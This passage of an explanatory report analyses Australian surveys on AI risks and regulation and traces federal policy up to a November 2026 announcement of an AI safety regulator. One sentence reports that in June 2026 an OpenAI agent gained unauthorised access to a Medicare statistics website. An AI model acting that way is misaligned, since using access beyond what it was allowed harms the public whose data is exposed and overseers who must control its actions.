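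The rise may not be entirely about AI, because Australians became gloomier about many things between the two polls. Lyons-Jones reports that 59% were pessimistic about the country's economic performance in 2026, up from 42% in 2024, and the share with a positive view of cultural diversity fell from 90% to 73%. Interviewing also began two days after the United States and Israel announced strikes on Iran. The general gloom may have made people more likely to see risks of any kind.

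But the war can't be the main cause, because other surveys showed a similar change before it began. Roy Morgan (2025) found that the share of Australians who think AI creates more problems than it solves rose by 8 points to 65% between 2023 and October 2025.

Young people were the exception in 2024, when 55% of people aged 18 to 29 thought the benefits were greater than the risks, compared with 42% of those aged 45 to 59 and 36% of those aged 60 and over (Neelam, *Artificial intelligence*). Lyons-Jones gives no age figures for 2026 but writes that the trend "holds uniformly" across age groups. If each group's share fell by the national 11 points, it would now be 44% among the youngest, 31% among those aged 45 to 59 and 25% among the oldest.

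SafeAI's survey from January 2026 fits that estimate fairly well. It found that 41% of people under 30 thought the benefits were greater, as did 43% of those aged 30 to 44, 30% of those aged 45 to 59 and 19% of those aged 60 and over. AI's supporters are probably no longer a majority among young adults, who may not be the age group most in favour of it. In Roy Morgan's survey, people aged 35 to 49 were the least sceptical, although 62% of them still thought that AI creates more problems than it solves.

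### Why do other surveys give lower figures?

The surveys offered people different answers. The last column of the table leaves out everyone who didn't take a side.

| Survey | Answers on offer | Risks greater | Benefits greater | Neither or unsure | Risks, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowy Poll, 2024 | Two sides; few "don't know" answers | 52% | 45% | 3% | 54% |
| Trust study, late 2024 | Seven points, with "balanced" in the middle | 46% | 30% | 24% | 61% |
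| Roy Morgan, October 2025 | Two sides: more problems, or solves more | 65% | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Minderoo/Talbot Mills, January 2026 | Two sides, plus "unsure" | 46% | 33% | 21% | 58% |
| Lowy Poll, March 2026 | Two sides; few "don't know" answers | 64% | 34% | 2% | 65% |

SARA 2024 also found opinion divided, with about four in ten Australians on each side.

In the four surveys since late 2024, the share who favour the benefits has stayed between 30% and 35%, while the share who choose the risks has ranged from 46% to 65%. The share choosing the risks is higher in surveys where few or no people could take a middle position. The simplest explanation is that about a fifth of Australians have no firm view and mostly choose the risks when they have to pick a side. However, this relies on comparing different samples, because no survey has put both versions of the question to the same people.

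Undecided people probably don't account for the whole gap between SafeAI's 46% and the Lowy Poll's 64%. In SafeAI, 21% were unsure, and six in seven of them (18 percentage points) would have to say the risks outweigh the benefits to close the gap. The Lowy Poll's random sample may also include more people who are uncomfortable with technology.

Wording matters too. The Lowy question is about society, while the trust study asked how the benefits and risks compare "for you personally". The word "risk" may also make people more negative. In SafeAI's survey, 48% called AI positive for society, but only 33% said its benefits outweigh its risks. At least 15% of respondents therefore thought AI was good for society without agreeing that it was worth the risk. These views can be consistent, because someone can be pleased with AI so far and still worry about where it is heading.

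SafeAI's summary says that "most" Australians think the risks outweigh the benefits, but its result is 46%, which is the largest group but not a majority. The Lowy Poll does show a majority, though it would probably have been smaller if more people had felt free to say they were unsure.

The March 2026 figure for concern is 18 points higher than the January figure, but the two come from different questions, so concern may not have risen. Only repeats of the same question can show a trend. The Lowy Poll, Roy Morgan and the trust studies each repeated a question over about two years, and responses became less favourable to AI in all three.

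SafeAI's figure for the risks stayed at 46% between August 2025 and January 2026, but this is weak evidence that the trend has stopped. At the Lowy Poll's pace of about half a point a month, the figure would have risen by 2.5 points in five months, too little for two polls of 2,000 people to detect reliably.

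## What do Australians want the government to do about AI?

Most Australians want the government to regulate AI more firmly. Most also support creating an AI regulator when asked about it in a survey, but none of the surveys shows that they would prefer this to having existing regulators do more. The federal government still rejected a new regulator in May 2026, but announced an AI safety regulator that November.

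### Do Australians want a new regulator?

In SARA 2024, Noetel and colleagues found that 86% of Australians want a new government body dedicated to AI, similar to the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA). The TGA is the part of the federal health department that regulates medicines and medical devices. It already covers some AI because software and AI models can meet the legal definition of a medical device (TGA, 2026). For example, according to GovTech Review's *TGA focusing on the therapeutic use of AI in health care*, programs that transcribe medical appointments and also suggest diagnoses may have to be on the TGA's register before anyone can supply them in Australia. A similar body for AI could therefore keep products off the market.

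Many respondents can't have had that power in mind. The TGA (2024) found that only 64% of Australians had heard of the agency, so at least 22 of the 86 percentage points probably came from people who didn't know it and were supporting the general idea of an AI watchdog. The SARA researchers also paraphrase the question differently in two summaries. In one, people want a new government body, and in the other, they want a national government body to regulate AI. An existing agency would fit only the second description.

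In the trust study of late 2024, 77% of Australians said AI regulation was needed, compared with 70% of people across all 47 countries surveyed. Gillespie and colleagues also asked who should regulate AI. Respondents rated five options separately and could agree with all of them.

| AI should be regulated by | 47 countries | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 76% |
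| Industry, government and existing regulators together | 71% | 77% |
| The government and/or existing regulators | 69% | 80% |
| The industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | Chart only, no number |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | Chart only, no number |

A dedicated regulator had the least support internationally, although only 15% opposed it and 21% were neutral. The five international figures add up to 345%, so the average person agreed with about three and a half of the five options, which suggests people were mostly saying that somebody should regulate AI.

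SARA's 86% is also compatible with the 80% of Australians who chose "the government and/or existing regulators". Someone who wants the government to create a new agency could still agree that "the government" should regulate AI. If both figures are right, at least 66% of Australians would agree with both statements.

In iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI*, a report on the previous round of the trust studies, KPMG's James Mabbott said that people expected Australia to have an independent AI regulator. Two years later, the summaries of the Australian results listed the other kinds of government oversight but not an independent regulator.

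Two more surveys also found majority support for oversight of AI. Minderoo Foundation's *AI* (2025) reports that 79% of Australians supported an independent AI oversight body, though 13 of the 15 measures in the survey had more support. The Tech Policy Design Institute asked about laws instead of agencies. According to Lagonsin, 85% supported government oversight of AI, and 49% preferred rules for particular sectors, "either on its own or combined with an overarching AI Act", to a single standalone law. The 49% includes people who also want an AI Act, so it doesn't show how many would be content without one.

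A better question would ask people to choose between creating a new regulator and giving the same money and powers to existing ones. Many would probably say they didn't know, which would be reasonable for a question about how government agencies should be organised.

### What should the government do first?

SARA 2024 asked people to pick their top three priorities for government action. "Preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI" came first. At least a quarter of respondents picked each of five other priorities: safety audits before release, making companies liable for harm, preventing human extinction, reducing job losses and labelling AI-made content.

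The most popular option had an advantage because "dangerous" outcomes could include anything from bad medical advice to a war. Preventing extinction was a separate option, and fewer people chose it. The result is good evidence that Australians put safety ahead of spreading the benefits of AI, another option. It is weaker evidence that they put preventing catastrophe ahead of preventing everyday harms.

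The Tech Policy Design Institute's survey produced a different order. Its respondents gave priority to privacy and people's control over their own data, to employment and rights at work, and to misinformation. Worry about privacy is also common outside AI. *Australians more concerned about privacy as trust in AI languishes* (Gliddon and Pollock, 2026) reports that 87% of people in the privacy regulator's survey were more concerned about privacy than five years earlier. Privacy also came first in the May 2026 focus groups that Safe AI Campaign's *Data Privacy, Data Centres and Copyright* (2026) describes, but the 34 participants chose from a list of eight areas, none of which was about catastrophe.

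Support for safety testing is more consistent across the surveys. Testing was among the leading choices in SARA 2024, and 87% of the Minderoo Foundation's respondents supported making companies test AI for safety before release. This measure appeals to people with different worries, since a test could check whether an AI leaks private information and whether it helps people make weapons.

The share of Australians who want their country to lead internationally on AI is less clear. Noetel and his co-authors wrote in March 2024 that "nine in ten" wanted it to play a leading role in efforts to regulate AI. Their research summary gives eight in ten, and describes the question as covering the development of AI as well as its governance. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, an advocacy document, reports that 94% want Australia to lead on governance. The safest figure is "at least eight in ten".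 None of the three mentions what leadership would cost or how a country that builds few advanced AI systems would exercise it.

### Strict rules or a middle path?

When SARA 2025 respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Noetel also reports that 72% would put managing risks before driving innovation and that 83% think regulation already lags behind the technology.

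Surveys with an "unsure" option give similar results once the unsure are left out. In August 2025, 59% of the Minderoo Foundation's respondents said AI needed heavy regulation, while 31% said government involvement would stifle its benefits. Without the unsure, that is 66% to 34%. In January 2026, SafeAI's respondents chose strict rules over minimal ones by 69% to 22%, or 76% to 24% without the unsure. Roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of Australians with a preference therefore lean towards more regulation. In the August survey, people under 30 favoured heavy regulation by only 47% to 42%, compared with 75% to 15% among people aged 60 and over. People who used AI were evenly split.

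Most people choose a middle option when offered one. The Minderoo Foundation's six focus groups in 2025 gave their highest scores to a "balanced approach" and almost always scored strict rules above minimal ones, but most participants had little idea what a balanced approach would involve. In SafeAI's January 2026 survey, 53% chose the balanced approach, down from 61% in August, while support for strict rules rose from 28% to 36%. Only 5% wanted minimal rules.

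The 8-point rise in support for strict rules over five months is too large to be sampling error, which would rarely exceed 3 points here. But the August survey had asked the same people the question twice, and their support rose from 28% to 35% after they had answered more questions about AI. A change in the questions asked beforehand could therefore account for much of the rise between surveys. The focus groups also became more negative as they talked. People may want stricter rules once they have thought about AI, or a long list of risks may put them in a cautious mood.

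Wanting the government to act doesn't imply confidence in it. Only 35% of the Minderoo Foundation's respondents named the government among those they would most trust to write fair and safe AI rules, just ahead of an independent committee (30%). In the same survey, 62% wanted AI governance to be independent of both government and big technology companies. A Sydney woman in a Safe AI Campaign focus group acknowledged the lack of trust in government but said she would "distrust individual corporations more". SARA 2025 found only 23% of Australians trust technology companies to ensure AI is safe. Australians seem to choose the government mainly because they like the alternatives less.

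### How much do people know, and how much do they care?

Very few Australians follow AI policy. In the trust study, 10% knew of any AI law or policy in Australia. In January 2026, 9% of SafeAI's respondents had heard of the AI Safety Institute or the National AI Plan. The share was 17% among people under 30 and 2% among those aged 60 and over. Only 86 of the 2,010 respondents recalled any recent government announcement about AI, and more than a third of them could not say what it was.

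In the trust study, 30% of Australians thought that current rules and safeguards were adequate, 56% disagreed and 14% were neutral. Since so few knew of any rules, most were judging how safe they felt, or guessing. Australia has no general AI law, but its privacy, consumer and discrimination laws apply to AI too. Learning this might reassure some people and alarm others.

Few voters see AI as a pressing issue. When the Minderoo Foundation asked 2,004 people to name the key issue facing Australia in one word, cost of living came first and only one person mentioned AI. When asked directly, 69% said AI was important to them, compared with 88% for digital privacy and 84% for the future of employment. Support for regulation is therefore widespread but not strong, and a government could probably ignore it without losing many votes, at least until something went wrong.

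People can sensibly want AI regulated even if they know little about it, just as they can want safe food without knowing any food law. In the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey, support for regulation was 39% higher among people who broadly understood AI than among those who knew little or nothing about it. This is evidence against the idea that ignorance drives support for regulation, although people who use AI are less keen on strict rules.

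### From voluntary standards to a regulator

BABL AI's *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI* dates the government's first plan to 17 January 2024, the day before fieldwork for SARA 2024 began. The plan was to strengthen existing laws on privacy, online safety and disinformation, write a voluntary safety standard and set up an advisory body. The government also intended to make some safeguards mandatory for high-risk uses. Noetel and colleagues argued that the public wanted firmer measures.

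By August 2025 the governing Labor Party was divided over how to regulate AI. Good Ancestors Policy's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* contrasts Ed Husic, the former industry minister, who wanted an economy-wide approach, with Tim Ayres, the minister at the time, who preferred to use existing regulators. The Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, wanted to pause work on the mandatory safeguards until a review had found what existing regulators could not handle. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) replied that gaps were already visible. It drew on assessments by 64 experts of five national-scale threats from AI, and concluded that current protections against those threats were inadequate.

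The government adopted Ayres's approach at first. The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 kept existing laws as the foundation. In its March 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry, the Australian Government (2026) said it had provided A$29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. It said the institute "will not be a regulator".

Two months later a minister, Charlton, responded directly to one of the surveys. In his speech *Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*, which MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) dates to 5 May, he welcomed the Tech Policy Design Institute's findings and agreed that making AI safe would encourage people to use it. But he said the government had considered a central AI authority and decided against it. The March reply had also called preventing harm "essential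 to maintaining public trust", without giving a survey figure for the claim. In both documents, ministers accepted that Australians want safe AI but rejected the dedicated regulator that SARA's researchers said Australians wanted.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government still had a broad list of priorities in July. Carolino (2026), in *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, reported that the list included consumer protection, a digital duty of care, privacy, workplace safety and automated decisions. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "mandatory" safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. Companies will have to report security breaches and allow independent checks of their most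 advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) adds that the regulator will be able to punish companies that break the rules.

None of this is law yet. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expects legislation in early 2027 and says the government has not specified the penalties.

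The Medicare breach probably did more than the surveys to change the policy. Public support for regulation had been high for years, yet a minister had rejected a central authority only six months before the announcement. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) also presents the measures as following the breach. The surveys may still have contributed by making the change look politically safe.

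The planned regulator also seems narrower than the one in SARA's question, because its announced duties concern the companies that build the most advanced models. Existing regulators would presumably still handle many of the public's other worries, such as AI in hiring or the misuse of personal data. Australians may therefore get both a new regulator and oversight by existing ones, each of which they said they supported.

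### Would stronger rules make people trust and use AI?

The Productivity Commission argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort". It said badly designed rules could slow innovation and waste the productivity gains that AI might bring, and that privacy, consumer and discrimination laws already cover many of the harms. Charlton said that because AI is part of every industry, a central authority would duplicate the work of other regulators. He wanted each agency to take responsibility for AI instead of leaving it to another.

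Noetel replies that distrust holds back adoption more than regulation does. People don't trust the companies, they expect the government to do too little, and experts think the risks are far above what the public would accept. He predicts that people will use AI more once it is "genuinely trustworthy", and cites aviation, nuclear power and medicines, which each have their own rules. Macdonald's *Government light touch regulation* makes a similar case about AI at work.

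In the Tech Policy Design Institute's survey, 70% of respondents said they would use AI more under strong rules, and nearly half said they were open to AI but waiting for safeguards. Nine in ten SARA 2025 respondents said that measures such as mandatory safety testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

These are people's predictions about their own behaviour, however, and agreeing commits them to nothing. In the trust study, 83% of Australians said assurances would make them more willing to trust AI. Internationally, laws and policies on responsible use scored 84%, the same as training employees and monitoring accuracy. If every safeguard gets the same score, a government can't use the scores to choose between them. The Minderoo Foundation's graded question is more useful. In response, 68% of people said clear laws would give them at least moderately more trust in AI and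 64% said the same of an independent watchdog, but only 38% said so of an overseas system of regulation.

SARA 2025 also asked what stops people from using AI. Privacy was the most common answer, at 57%, while 32% said they didn't trust the companies. Noetel uses these figures to argue for AI-specific rules, but they support the Productivity Commission's position at least as well, because a stronger general privacy law might address the privacy concerns.

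In the trust study, people across all 47 countries who think AI regulation is adequate are much more likely to trust AI. The correlation is 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match, so differences in one statistically account for about 45% of the differences in the other (0.67² = 0.45). The correlation with using AI is weaker, at 0.45, which accounts for about 20%.

Neither correlation shows that better regulation would raise trust. The questions measured whether people *think* the rules are adequate, and someone who already trusts AI has little reason to want more rules. Some people also tend to agree with any statement, which may strengthen the link. People in India, Nigeria and China are unusually positive about both AI and its regulation, which would raise the correlation even if opinions about the two were unrelated within each country.

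Gillespie and colleagues also built a statistical model that compares several possible causes of trust. "Institutional" factors had the largest weight (0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks). But that category combines belief that the rules are adequate with confidence in governments, companies, universities and hospitals to use AI well, so the model can't separate the effect of a new law from the effect of confidence in a local hospital. It also rests on a single survey and assumes that these beliefs cause trust rather than the reverse.

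The European Union adopted a comprehensive AI law in 2024, yet late that year only 23% of Finns, 26% of Swedes and 33% of Germans thought AI regulation was adequate, similar to Australia's 30%. On the questions the study had also asked in 2022, the share in Germany had fallen from 41% to 31%. The law's first rules applied only from February 2025 and few Europeans knew about the law, so these figures aren't a fair test of it. But they do suggest that passing a law won't reassure people unless they notice it and see it work.

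Australia's recent experience also casts doubt on the claim that adoption depends on trust. Between 2022 and 2024, use of AI at work rose sharply while trust fell, and the country had no AI-specific law. People evidently use tools they don't fully trust when the tools are convenient or their employer expects it. Use might have grown faster under stronger rules, most plausibly for sensitive purposes such as health advice. In August 2025, only 43% of Australians trusted AI's answers on health, compared with 72% for recipes. The argument for regulation as protection against harm doesn't depend on whether it would increase adoption.
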